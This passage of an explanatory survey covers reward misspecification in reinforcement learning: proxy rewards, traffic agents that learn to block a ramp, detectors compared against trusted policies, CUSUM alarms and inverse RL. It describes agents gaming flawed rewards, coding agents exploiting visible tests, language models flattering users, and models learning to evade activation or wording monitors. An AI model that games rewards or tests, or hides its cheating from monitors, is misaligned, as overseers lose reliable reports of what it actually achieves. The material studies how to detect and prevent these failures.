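A follow-up by Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, removed that last advantage by asking 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. With only five or six people in each group, both averages have standard errors of nearly 20 percentage points. Participants reported a 30% lower workload with the coefficient, but they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. The researchers therefore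 developed a smooth version of the coefficient that a computer can maximise directly.

The number of comparisons needed varies a lot. In the small grid game, coefficients from 12 runs (66 pairs) closely matched those from 1,200 runs. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested the coefficient in a racing simulator and found that it reliably predicted people's later preferences only once the dataset was large enough. The full dataset held 400 preferences, but the main experiments had collected at most 40, too few for the coefficient to have helped much.

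### A driving test with few questions

A few well-chosen pairs can be as informative as many random ones. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) had earlier looked for the smallest set of questions needed to tell whether an agent's reward leads to the behaviour a person wants. They assumed that the agent acts optimally for a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

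For the boat, it is enough to ask whether the agent ranks racing above the loop and whether it ranks racing above drifting. The first ranking requires w₁ + w₂ > 1.2w₁, or w₂ > 0.2w₁, and the second requires w₁ + w₂ > 0. Any agent that meets both conditions and maximises its reward will race. Neither question is enough alone. For example, an agent with w₁ = −5 and w₂ = 1 is penalised so heavily for hitting targets that it ranks racing above the loop but below drifting.

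Brown and colleagues also needed just two such questions in a grid world where an agent has to cross an island without stepping into the water. In a driving simulation, one test of six questions, drawn from 100 preferences, classified every reward function correctly when a computer simulated the human. A pilot study with real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy. The method suits agents that can rank two runs. Exact verification is impossible when the tester can only query the agent for the action it would take.

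A reward that passes the test in one environment can still be wrong in another. For example, a finishing bonus that keeps the boat racing becomes too small once the boat has longer to circle. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) raise this objection to judging a reward by the agent it trains in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They compare two reward functions directly, without training an agent, and prove that if the distance between them is small, the best policy for one does nearly as well under the other, even when the environment responds differently. Checking a reward this way requires already having a correct one to compare it with.

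Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built environments are enough to test an agent for every environment with the same states and reward. But the tester must know the right reward exactly, be free to build any environment, and be able to read the agent's complete policy in both.

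## Traffic and epidemic controllers: comparing a policy with a trusted one

A reward function can start to cause failures when only the agent's ability changes. In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt published the first systematic study of this problem, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They gave agents deliberately flawed proxy rewards and used a correct one, the true reward, to measure what the agents achieved.

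They used four environments. In a traffic simulator, the agent steers a few self-driving cars among human drivers. In an epidemic simulator, it sets the level of lockdown during a COVID-19 outbreak. In a medical simulator, it doses insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the last environment is the Atari game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed rewards of three kinds:

- **Misweighting.** The reward contains the right features but gives them the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes.
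- **Ontological error.** The reward uses a different quantity from the one that matters, such as average speed instead of commuting time.
- **Wrong scope.** The reward measures the right thing in too small an area, such as the stretch of road near a junction.

They then varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the neural network, how finely the agent could set its actions, how noisy its observations were, and how long it trained. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. True reward fell as capability rose under five of the nine flawed rewards, suddenly in four of those cases.

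### A car that parks on the ramp

In the clearest example, cars merge from a ramp onto a highway. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the self-driving cars on the ramp, which blocked the cars behind them and let the highway traffic speed past.

A hypothetical example shows why this earns more reward. Suppose 16 cars are on the highway and 4 are on the ramp, all with 600 metres to go. If the ramp cars merge, all 20 cars slow to 15 metres per second and arrive after 40 seconds. If the first ramp car parks, the highway cars travel at 25 metres per second and the ramp cars stay stopped.

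| | Average speed (m/s) | Average commute after 10 minutes (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | 15 | 40 |
| Block the ramp | 20 | 139 and rising |

A stationary car can lower the average speed only by its own share, but its commuting time grows without limit. A success check that averaged only completed trips would leave out the ramp cars, which never finish theirs, and would therefore show the average commute falling from 40 seconds to 24.

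Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measured the damage from training on a proxy reward in three of the simulators. They compared the trained agents with a sensible base policy, such as one that imitates a standard model of human driving. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. All the values are negative because they measure penalties, so values closer to zero are better.

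| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy reward | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The last row shows that the same kind of learner can do the tasks, which leaves the proxy reward as the cause. The glucose proxy here favours cheap insulin over the patient's health. Pan and colleagues did roughly the reverse, using health risk as the proxy and total cost as the true reward.

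These proxies all seem reasonable beforehand, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that each correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. When people drive normally, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. The correlation breaks down only in situations that human drivers rarely create, such as a car waiting on a ramp indefinitely.

The epidemic proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) gives its weights as 10 for infections, 0.1 for keeping restrictions low and 0.01 for changing them smoothly. The true reward adds political cost with a weight of 10, the same as infections. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, a larger network imposed restrictions much sooner than a smaller one. This kept intensive-care wards from filling up, but it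 incurred the political cost that the proxy omits.

### Sudden shifts

Pan and colleagues call a sudden fall in true reward a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. The agent's strategy changes when its capability passes a certain level. At the junction, better merging gradually raises both average speed and true reward. Once an agent can find the blocking strategy, switching to it greatly raises average speed, but the true reward collapses.

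Success with weaker agents is therefore poor evidence that a reward will work with stronger ones. A plot of true reward against network size for the small networks would show no sign of trouble. The racing boat's success rate also fell only after the agent had found the lagoon, but the traffic designers have a harder problem because the fall may come years later, when someone installs a larger network.

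In Ng's comparison of returns, the old controller takes the place of the human pilot. In the invented example, it gets everyone home with an average speed of 15, while the new controller fails with an average speed of 20. Because the new controller fails despite its higher return, the comparison points to a fault in the reward, although the designers might blame the new network.

More capable agents do not always exploit a flawed reward more. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how much worse coding agents do on hidden tests than on visible ones, which they can optimise for. Nearly all models did well on the visible tests, and stronger models had a smaller gap, though even the strongest had one. This does not contradict Pan and colleagues, who changed one aspect of an agent at a time and trained every version on the flawed reward. *SpecBench* compares finished models that differ in many ways, and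 the stronger ones are better at working out what the tests are meant to check.

An agent's behaviour at the start of training is also a poor guide to whether it will later exploit the reward. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict, before training begins, the first step at which at least half of an agent's runs exploit the reward. The prediction has to take into account the whole training set-up, not just the starting policy, because a policy that hardly ever cheats at first may discover an exploit and quickly come to rely on it.

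The true reward sometimes levels off instead of falling when cheating begins. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies language models that can cheat on number puzzles, it fell at that point for two models and levelled off for two others. A designer who saw it level off could easily conclude that the model had learned all it could.

### Polynomaly: measuring the distance from a trusted policy

Because capability thresholds are hard to foresee, Pan and colleagues proposed checking each new policy before anyone uses it. Their benchmark for this, Polynomaly, assumes that the designers already have one policy they trust. Its performance is only moderate, but people know that it behaves acceptably. A detector has to decide whether an unknown policy is acceptable or exploits the reward, without seeing the true reward. Their baseline detectors work as follows:

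1. Run a policy in the environment and record the states it visits.
2. In each state, look up the probabilities that the trusted policy and the unknown policy give to each action.
3. Calculate the distance between these two sets of probabilities.
4. Combine the distances into one score, either their mean or their range, which is the largest minus the smallest.
5. Flag the unknown policy if the score is above a threshold.

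One of the distances they used is the Hellinger distance. If the trusted policy takes action a with probability p(a) and the unknown policy takes it with probability q(a), the distance is

H = √( ½ Σ (√p(a) − √q(a))² )

where the sum runs over all actions. H is 0 if the policies agree completely and 1 if they never choose the same action. Suppose the trusted policy accelerates with probability 0.9 and brakes with probability 0.1. A policy with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 is at a distance of 0.10, and one with 0.1 and 0.9 is at a distance of 0.63. The other measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each policy with the average of the two.

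Each figure below is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, wrong scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of commute | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
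| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, no political cost | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector falls below 60% on at least one task. The range works best on the epidemic, where the mean Jensen–Shannon score is slightly worse than guessing, and worst on the wrong-scope task, where both means do fairly well. Designers who don't know what is wrong with their reward therefore can't tell which detector to use. The tests also seem to have been small, since all three epidemic scores are multiples of 1/42, which would fit a set of only 13 policies, six of one kind and seven of the other.

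One likely reason for the failures is that a mean can hide rare but decisive differences. Suppose a bad policy is at a distance of 0.05 from the trusted one in 95 steps and 0.6 in the 5 steps that matter. Its mean distance is 0.078. A harmless policy with a slightly different driving style might be at a distance of 0.1 in every step, so it would look more suspicious by the mean. Ranking by the range is correct here, since the range is 0.55 for the bad policy and 0 for the harmless one. A lockdown imposed too early may be one of these rare differences.

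Distance from the trusted policy also doesn't show whether a policy is better or worse. A much better policy has to act differently from the trusted one, and a more moderate trusted policy leaves more room for harmless improvement. Finally, the percentages summarise performance over all possible thresholds, but in practice someone has to pick one, probably without any examples of the failure it is supposed to catch.

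### Comparing where policies end up

Small differences in action can also add up. Suppose a glucose controller makes an error with permanent effects in 1% of hours, and a new controller makes it in 2%. The Hellinger distance between them is only 0.03 in each hour, but after 100 hours, 37% of patients under the old controller have avoided the error, compared with 13% under the new one. Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in the glucose simulator, where a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy left patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

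They therefore compare how often the two policies visit each state or take each action there. If the base policy spends a share μ₀(s, a) of its time on a state and action, and the new policy a share μ(s, a), the chi-squared divergence is

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1

If traffic is jammed 1% of the time under the base policy and 50% of the time under the new one, the divergence is 0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99 − 1 ≈ 24. It is large because it gives heavy weight to states that were rare under the base policy.

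Laidlaw and colleagues used these distances to prevent reward hacking during training, by subtracting a penalty for differing from the base policy. With the best penalty on differences in action, the epidemic and glucose agents did about as well as the base policy, at −12.2 and −73.4. With the best penalty on differences in visits, they reached −10.2 and −47.6. The traffic agent improved under both. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a penalty on action differences can't guarantee an improvement. For a broad family of distances and any scaling of the penalty, there is an environment where some policy improves its penalised proxy return but has a lower true reward than the base policy.

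Liu and colleagues point out that Laidlaw's group chose the best settings by looking at the true reward, which designers don't have in practice. They also derive a bound that can serve as a check on a finished policy. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and let g be the new policy's gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations of the proxy under the base policy. The gain in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is at least

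r g − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²)

This is positive if g is positive and g² > (1 − r²) χ². For the traffic jam, with χ² of about 24 and r = 0.8, the proxy gain would have to be at least 3 standard deviations to guarantee that the true reward had improved.

Unlike a threshold on distance, this rule allows a policy to differ a lot from the base policy if the proxy gain is large enough. But it needs an estimate of r, and it doesn't cover a policy that visits states the base policy never visits, such as an endless wait on the ramp, because the proxy and the true reward may differ by any amount there. A policy that fails the check may be exploiting the reward or may be doing something new.

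The shares of time are also hard to measure. Both groups estimate them by training a classifier to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Liu and colleagues found that Laidlaw's group had trained its classifier too little, so agents still spent time in states the base policy never visits, and more training reduced that time. In the epidemic and glucose simulators, Liu and colleagues' own classifier detected no such states, which they say could mean it missed rare events.

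Their method can also help diagnose a flawed proxy. Among rewards that correlate with the proxy, it searches for the one under which a given policy does worst. If that reward is a weighted sum of features, the weights show where the policy is most vulnerable, and designers can revise those parts of the proxy. The search covers only the features designers have listed, so it could not reveal that the epidemic designers had forgotten political cost. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill showed on the same benchmarks that a trusted policy can also help repair a reward (*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, 2025).

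### Later detectors

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) changes details that should not affect an agent's score, such as the formatting of an answer or a bug in the simulated physics. An agent whose high score depends on such a detail is probably gaming the evaluator. On 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from 15 reinforcement learning environments, the method found 81.7% of the gaming, and 78.4% of its alarms were correct. It seems better suited to finding a quirk in the reward than a missing penalty, because it can't change a term that the reward lacks.

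Developers of language models often track how far a model's outputs have drifted from the starting model's. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a model can learn to flatter its users while barely changing this measure. Comparing visits instead of actions would not help much, because Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two kinds of distance are the same for a chatbot that answers a single prompt.

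Several groups have therefore turned to other evidence, such as the reasoning a model writes while it works through a problem. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that training on a misspecified reward makes this reasoning less informative to a monitor. *HackTrace* (2026) detects shortcuts in coding tasks from a model's activations, the numbers its network computes while it generates text. A detector has to keep working once developers penalise the model for setting it off, since training then rewards evasion. After such training, HackTrace's detector still recognised shortcuts in the model's own output, but the model learned to evade a detector that used only the wording.

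*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) also tested activation monitors after the models were trained. The monitors still flagged nearly all the cheating in a set of 553 labelled responses, with few false alarms. The test used the same responses as before training, so it does not show whether the monitors would catch new ways of cheating that developed during training.

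*IR³* (2026) is closest to Polynomaly because it compares a language model with its version from before reinforcement learning. It infers which reward would have produced the change, rather than reducing the difference to a distance, so developers can inspect that reward for signs of hacking. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which the trained model replaces the human demonstrator.

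## Agents that track their own success rate

A correct reward function can become wrong over time, as the vacuum's did when its owners got a dog and needed the kitchen cleaned instead of the living room. An agent that records its successes and failures could notice that something is wrong, and several research groups have built agents that monitor themselves this way. Most of these agents look for changes in the world, and their methods only partly apply to changes in what people want.

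### The metacognitive loop

*Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (Anderson and Perlis, 2005) proposed that an agent run a "metacognitive loop". The agent holds expectations about its own performance, notes when events violate them, assesses the likely cause and puts a response in place. One of its examples is a driverless vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a US government race, that kept trying to drive through a fence it could not see. If the vehicle had expected to move forward, it could have noticed that it wasn't moving and tried something else, given up or asked for help, even without knowing about the fence.

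Anderson and Perlis tested the loop on an 8-by-8 grid with a reward in each of two opposite corners. Standard reinforcement learners took 10,000 actions, enough to learn a very good policy, and then the values of the two rewards abruptly changed. The bigger the change, the worse these learners did afterwards. The researchers then gave a learner expectations about its average reward per turn, the average time between rewards and the amount of reward in each state.

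A simple version relearned its whole policy after every three violations of its expectations. It did better than the standard learners after large changes. A more sophisticated version could also ignore a violation or make a small adjustment. If rewards began to arrive less often, it first assumed that it was stuck in a loop and explored more for a while. If that didn't help, or if the size of the rewards was also far from what it expected, it treated the world as changed and relearned its policy. This version did best overall, though it was somewhat weak after medium-sized changes.

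All the expectations in this test concern reward. After the dog arrives, the vacuum still earns its usual 10 points for cleaning the living room, at the usual rate and in the usual places, so it would meet them all. To detect its failure, it would need an expectation about passing the owners' check.

### An agent that predicts whether it will succeed

In *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, Valiente and Pilly (2024) trained an agent to predict its own chance of completing a task. They built one version for a robot arm and another for a language model.

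The robot version extends Dreamer-v3, a reinforcement learning system that learns a model of its environment and practises in imagined runs. Valiente and Pilly added a component that predicts whether and how soon the agent will succeed. It has five outputs, ψ₁ to ψ₅, which are probabilities of success by successive fractions of the time limit. The simulator reports each real success, and the component learns from these reports. To choose an action, MUSE imagines the next ten steps, and at each one it shifts its internal description of the situation, s, in the direction that most increases predicted success:

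s ← s + β ∇ₛ( ψ₁(s) + … + ψ₅(s) ), with β = 0.02

The policy then acts as if it were in the shifted situation.

After training on ten tasks in the Meta-World simulator, such as opening a door, MUSE had 20 attempts at each of ten new tasks. It solved seven, while plain Dreamer-v3 solved none. MUSE predicted its own success with 92% accuracy, compared with 39% when Valiente and Pilly used Dreamer's estimates of future reward. The 39% means little, because they counted every estimate above the median as a prediction of success, a rule that predicts success half the time even for an agent that solves nothing.

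The language-model version of MUSE plays ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. At each step the model writes five possible plans for what to do next, a separate network scores each plan's chance of success, and the agent takes the first action of the highest-scoring plan. In one run, when the agent was already holding a bowl, a plan to take it to the sink scored 0.87, while two plans to pick it up again scored 0.63 and 0.64. On 134 new chores, MUSE succeeded 84% of the time, and 90% after five practice attempts at each. Reflexion, an agent that writes itself notes about past attempts, went from 45% to 51%. The success predictions may not explain all of MUSE's advantage, since Valiente and Pilly attribute part of it to training MUSE's language model on successful runs.

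When MUSE predicts failure, it looks for another way to do the task but does not revise the reward. It assumes that the success signal describes the task correctly. If that signal came from the vacuum's owners, MUSE might learn that plans ending in the kitchen succeed more often, but the reward function would still reward collecting dust in the living room. If the manufacturer had built the signal into the software, MUSE would keep predicting success in the living room, and its predictions would be correct by the manufacturer's original standard.

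The record of successes also has to come from a source other than the agent's own judgment. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), an agent based on Gemini estimated its chance of having succeeded at 77% on average, but it succeeded 22% of the time.

Training against real outcomes helps an agent estimate its chance of success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a language model to state its confidence c at every step of a task, with a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the whole attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The expected reward is highest when c equals the true probability of success. In ALFWorld, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, and was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the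 same task.

If the agent learned to predict its success rate before the dog arrived, its prediction would stay high afterwards, at least until it retrained on the new failures. The sign of trouble is therefore a run of failures that the agent did not predict.

### How many failures justify an alarm

Even a reliable agent fails now and then. A standard way to tell bad luck from a real change is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, apply to reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.3 at some unknown time. After each task, the test adds the logarithm of the outcome's probability at the new rate divided by its probability at the old one:

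- A failure adds ln(0.7/0.1) = ln 7 ≈ 1.95.
- A success adds ln(0.3/0.9) = −ln 3 ≈ −1.10.

The sum W never goes below 0, so a long run of past successes cannot mask new failures. With L for the amount added after task t, the rule is

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + L_t)

and the alarm goes off when W exceeds 5. Three straight failures are enough, since 3 × 1.95 is about 5.84. A mixed run takes longer:

| Task | Outcome | Sum |
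|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0 |
| 2 | Failure | 1.95 |
| 3 | Failure | 3.89 |
| 4 | Success | 2.79 |
| 5 | Failure | 4.74 |
| 6 | Failure | 6.69, alarm |

While the success rate is still 0.9, each task lowers the sum by about 0.79 on average, which keeps it close to 0. After the change, the sum rises by 0.7 × 1.95 − 0.3 × 1.10 ≈ 1.03 per task on average, so the alarm comes after about 5/1.03 ≈ 4.8 tasks.

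A threshold of h guarantees an average of at most one false alarm every eʰ tasks. For h = 5 that limit is one in 148 tasks, and with these success rates the average is about one in 760. Lowering the threshold to 3 would trigger the alarm after two straight failures, but the guaranteed limit would rise to one false alarm in 20 tasks. Alegre and colleagues cite a proof that, when designers tolerate very few false alarms, no other test has a shorter average delay in the worst case.

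The proof assumes that the designers know both success rates. If success fell only to 0.6, the same test would need about 15 tasks on average. Tasks also differ in difficulty, and an agent's predictions of its own success could help account for this. If the change divides every chance of success by three, a failure on a task with a predicted chance of 0.9 adds 1.95, as before, but a failure on one with a predicted chance of 0.5 adds only ln(0.83/0.5) ≈ 0.51. The test would have to use predictions made before the suspected change, because a predictor that keeps learning soon lowers its predictions to match the new success rate.

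The alarm shows that the agent's success rate has fallen, but not why. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses detection only to warn that past experience may mislead the agent, and treats the response as a separate step. Finding the cause still requires something like the Bayesian comparison in the helicopter example.

### Changes in rewards, dynamics and goals

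Alegre and colleagues do not run CUSUM on successes. Their agent learns to predict the next state and reward, and the test looks for a run of events that fits a different set of predictions better. The agent then switches to a policy it has already learned for such conditions or learns a new one. Which changes a test can detect depends on the data it gets:

| Change | Example | Observed rewards | Effects of actions | Owners' check |
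|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | A software update pays for kitchen dust instead | Change | Same | Depends on what the owners want |
| Dynamics | Someone moves the sofa | Usually fall | Change | More failures |
| Intended goal | The owners get a dog, and the reward stays as it was | Same | Same | More failures |

Research on non-stationary reinforcement learning, which studies environments that change over time, is mostly about the first two rows. *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes changes in rewards, dynamics and observations. It describes a change in rewards as a new goal that the agent has to discover. The agent can discover this goal because the new rewards reveal it.

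*Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (De la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2026) uses "goal" in the same way. Its agent, MORPHIN, crosses a 9 by 9 grid to a corner worth 100 points, and every 300 episodes the points move to the opposite corner. MORPHIN monitors its total reward per episode with the Page-Hinkley test, which raises an alarm when the reward departs far enough from its running average. After an alarm, MORPHIN explores again and learns faster until its predictions improve. It relearned the task in 136 to 175 episodes after each move. An ordinary learner took 256 episodes after the first move and failed to relearn the task within 300 episodes after the later moves.

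MORPHIN detects that the goal has moved because it reaches the old corner and doesn't get the 100 points. If the designers had wanted it to go to the other corner but had left the points where they were, it would have kept collecting them and the test would have detected nothing.

No test on observed rewards, however sensitive, can overcome this. The probability of a run is the product of the policy's probabilities π(a | s) and the environment's probabilities P(s′ | s, a) over all its steps, and the reward function then determines the rewards. None of this depends on the success check Φ, so if only Φ changes, every sequence of states, actions and rewards is exactly as likely as before. The ratio inside the CUSUM logarithm is then always 1, so each step adds ln 1 = 0 and the sum never rises.

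Tests on reward can also miss changes they could in principle detect. In a traffic-light simulation, MORPHIN detected an increase in traffic at episode 3,000 but missed a decrease at episode 8,000, because the new rewards lay within the range of earlier rewards.

### Detectors that monitor dynamics and behaviour

A designer can test rewards and dynamics separately to find out which has changed. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) keeps one record of the rewards for each combination of state, action and step in an episode, and another of how often each next state follows. A shift in the average of any record triggers an alarm. Because a good learner seldom takes actions it rates as inferior, DARLING regularly inserts episodes in which the agent acts at random, and uses their results only for detection.

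Testing this thoroughly on a grid of 25 cells, with four actions and 20-step episodes, would require 2,000 reward records and 50,000 records of next states. Indirect testing can require far more data. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that MASTER, an earlier detector that checks for violations of a learner's performance guarantees, would need more than 10¹⁹ episodes in their simplest setting before it could raise an alarm.

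*Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025) describes a method that needs neither rewards nor a model of the environment. It represents each run as a sequence of visited states and measures how far that sequence is from a reference path. One such measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other.

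Their main test uses a 5 by 5 maze in which a move goes the intended way 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. They generated 1,000 runs, added random noise to the movement probabilities, generated more runs under the same policy and checked whether the average distance had changed significantly. Across four noise levels and two kinds of policy, three of their ten measures detected all eight changes, and the weakest detected five. None gave a false alarm in ten tests without a change, but ten tests are too few to show much, since a measure with a 5% false-alarm rate would still give none about 60% of the time.

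The size of the distance is also hard to interpret. Under the fixed policy, the average Levenshtein distance was 2.65 without noise and 2.75, 2.19, 3.05 and 2.73 at the four increasing noise levels, so it did not rise steadily with the size of the change. In a second experiment, an agent balanced a pole on a cart while gravity increased in seven small steps. The Jaro-Winkler measure, which had detected every change in the maze, detected only three of the seven. Lee and Shim also trained a new agent at each level of gravity, so differences in behaviour could come from the new policy as well as the stronger gravity.

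This detector would probably flag a robot vacuum that finds a new way around the sofa and still cleans the room, but it would not flag one that follows its old route through a room the owners no longer care about.

### Changes that leave no trace

Some changes in dynamics are just as invisible while the agent sticks to its usual behaviour. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study machines in which one part, such as a motor, weakens while the current task doesn't use it. For example, if the vacuum's route has only right turns, it can clean perfectly with a worn-out left-turn motor. The fault becomes detectable only when the next task needs a left turn.

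The proof begins with the set of state-action pairs for which the fault changes what happens next. If the current policy never enters this set, every transition probability along its runs is the same with and without the fault, so the runs have the same distribution. Therefore, no statistic calculated from those runs can reveal the fault, whether it uses rewards, successes or prediction errors, and however many runs the agent collects. To detect the fault, the agent has to take an action that its policy would not take.

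Nguyen and Huynh's method prepares a machine for a new task before anyone knows what the task will be:

1. The agent runs short test movements, each designed to exercise one part.
2. It compares each response with the predicted responses of a healthy machine and of one with that part weakened, and updates the probability that each part is faulty. It chooses the next test by how much it should reduce the expected loss on future tasks for its cost.
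3. It uses these responses and a few further runs to estimate how much strength the part has left, and scales its commands to compensate. A motor known to have 35% of its strength would need commands about 2.9 times as large, as far as its limits allow.
4. For each possible task, it calculates a cautious lower bound on its return. For 90% confidence, this is the predicted average minus three standard deviations. If the bound is too low, the agent uses a safe fallback policy instead.

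They compared the method with seven others on six simulated robots, each with a hidden fault. The table shows the percentage of faults detected.

| Robot | Random tests | Best of the seven other methods | Nguyen and Huynh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 8.5 | 32.5 | 55.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.5 | 33.5 | 75.0 |
| Hopper | 88.0 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Humanoid | 3.5 | 24.0 | 16.5 |
| Swimmer | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
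| Walker2d | 30.5 | 77.0 | 73.5 |

Probing makes hidden faults detectable, but they can still be hard to find, as the Humanoid results show. The method finds more faults when it can run more tests. In a separate experiment, it found about 20% of faults when it had time for two tests before the new task and 48% when it had time for four. On Walker2d, it found slightly fewer faults than the best competing method but still achieved the highest return, probably because it estimates more accurately how much strength a part has left.

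Probing would not help the vacuum find out about the dog, because each action in every room has the same effect and earns the same reward as before. The robot can only learn of the change from people, so of the responses that Anderson and Perlis list, only asking for help fits. If the owners report after each run whether they are satisfied, three complaints in a row will set off the CUSUM alarm. But the robot can't tell from a complaint alone whether they now want the kitchen cleaned, or the hall, or the living room at a different time of day.

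## Recovering a reward from demonstrations: taxi drivers and the maximum-entropy method

The vacuum's owners could show what they want now by steering it round the kitchen a few times. The designers could then use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer a new reward from those runs and train the vacuum on it.

A robot that only copies the recorded movements does badly when the situation changes. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where repeating a recorded drive would not work because the traffic is different each time. An agent with the right reward can work out what to do in traffic the demonstrator never met. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes an early description of the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

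### Rewards that make the demonstrator optimal

That description comes from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out three IRL algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The first assumes that the designers know the demonstrator's whole policy and that this policy is optimal. Call the demonstrator's action in each state a₁. Let R be the list of the states' rewards, and let P_a be the table of probabilities of going from each state to each other state under action a. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

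(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

in every state. Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R lists the value of each state, meaning its own reward plus the discounted rewards that follow under the demonstrator's policy. The condition is that a₁ leads on average to states at least as valuable as any other action would.

For example, suppose a boat is always either in a lagoon or at the finish. At each step the demonstrator can send it to either place, and always chooses the finish. The future is then the same from both places, so their values differ only by their own rewards, and the condition becomes R(finish) ≥ R(lagoon). Rewards of 1 for the finish and 0 for the lagoon meet this condition, but so do 100 and 99, or 0 and 0. If every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, so an agent trained on that reward could do anything. Ng and Russell treat this reward ambiguity as a key issue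 for all three algorithms.

Their remedy is to pick, from all the rewards that meet the condition, the one that best separates the demonstrator's action from the next best. They subtract a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, which favours simple rewards that are zero in most states, and they limit the size of each reward so that the gap can't grow for ever. A computer can solve this quickly by linear programming. In the boat example, with rewards between −1 and 1, the quantity to maximise is

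2(R(finish) − R(lagoon)) − λ(|R(finish)| + |R(lagoon)|)

For λ below 2, the recovered reward is 1 for the finish and −1 for the lagoon. For λ above 2, both rewards are zero, so too strong a preference for small rewards brings back the useless solution.

The second algorithm handles large problems by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features. The third needs only recorded runs. It starts from a random policy and looks for the weights that give the demonstrator the biggest advantage over every policy found so far. It then finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats.

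### Matching the demonstrator's features

Abbeel and Ng showed that an agent can do as well as the demonstrator even if nobody ever finds the true weights. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's return is

w₁ × (average total of feature 1) + w₂ × (average total of feature 2) + …

Two policies with the same average totals therefore have the same return, whatever the weights. If the average totals are within a distance ε of each other, the returns differ by at most ε for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. So the learner only has to match the demonstrator's average totals to get the same return.

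The simpler of their two algorithms works as follows:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its average features.
2. Set the weights to the demonstrator's average features minus the learner's. Stop if the difference is small enough.
3. Find the best policy for these weights.
4. Mix this policy with the earlier ones so that the average features come as close as possible to the demonstrator's, and go back to step 2.

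Suppose ten people demonstrate the game in which the boat can loop, race or drift. Eight race, one gets distracted and loops in the lagoon, and one drifts. Their averages are 0.92 for targets, counted in tens, and 0.8 for finishing. If the learner starts by drifting, its features are (0, 0) and the first weights are (0.92, 0.8), which make racing the best course. The mixture of drifting and racing closest to the demonstrators' averages is then 86% racing and 14% drifting, with features of (0.86, 0.86). It finishes slightly too often and hits slightly too few targets, so the next weights are (0.06, −0.06). These reward targets and penalise finishing, which makes looping the best course.

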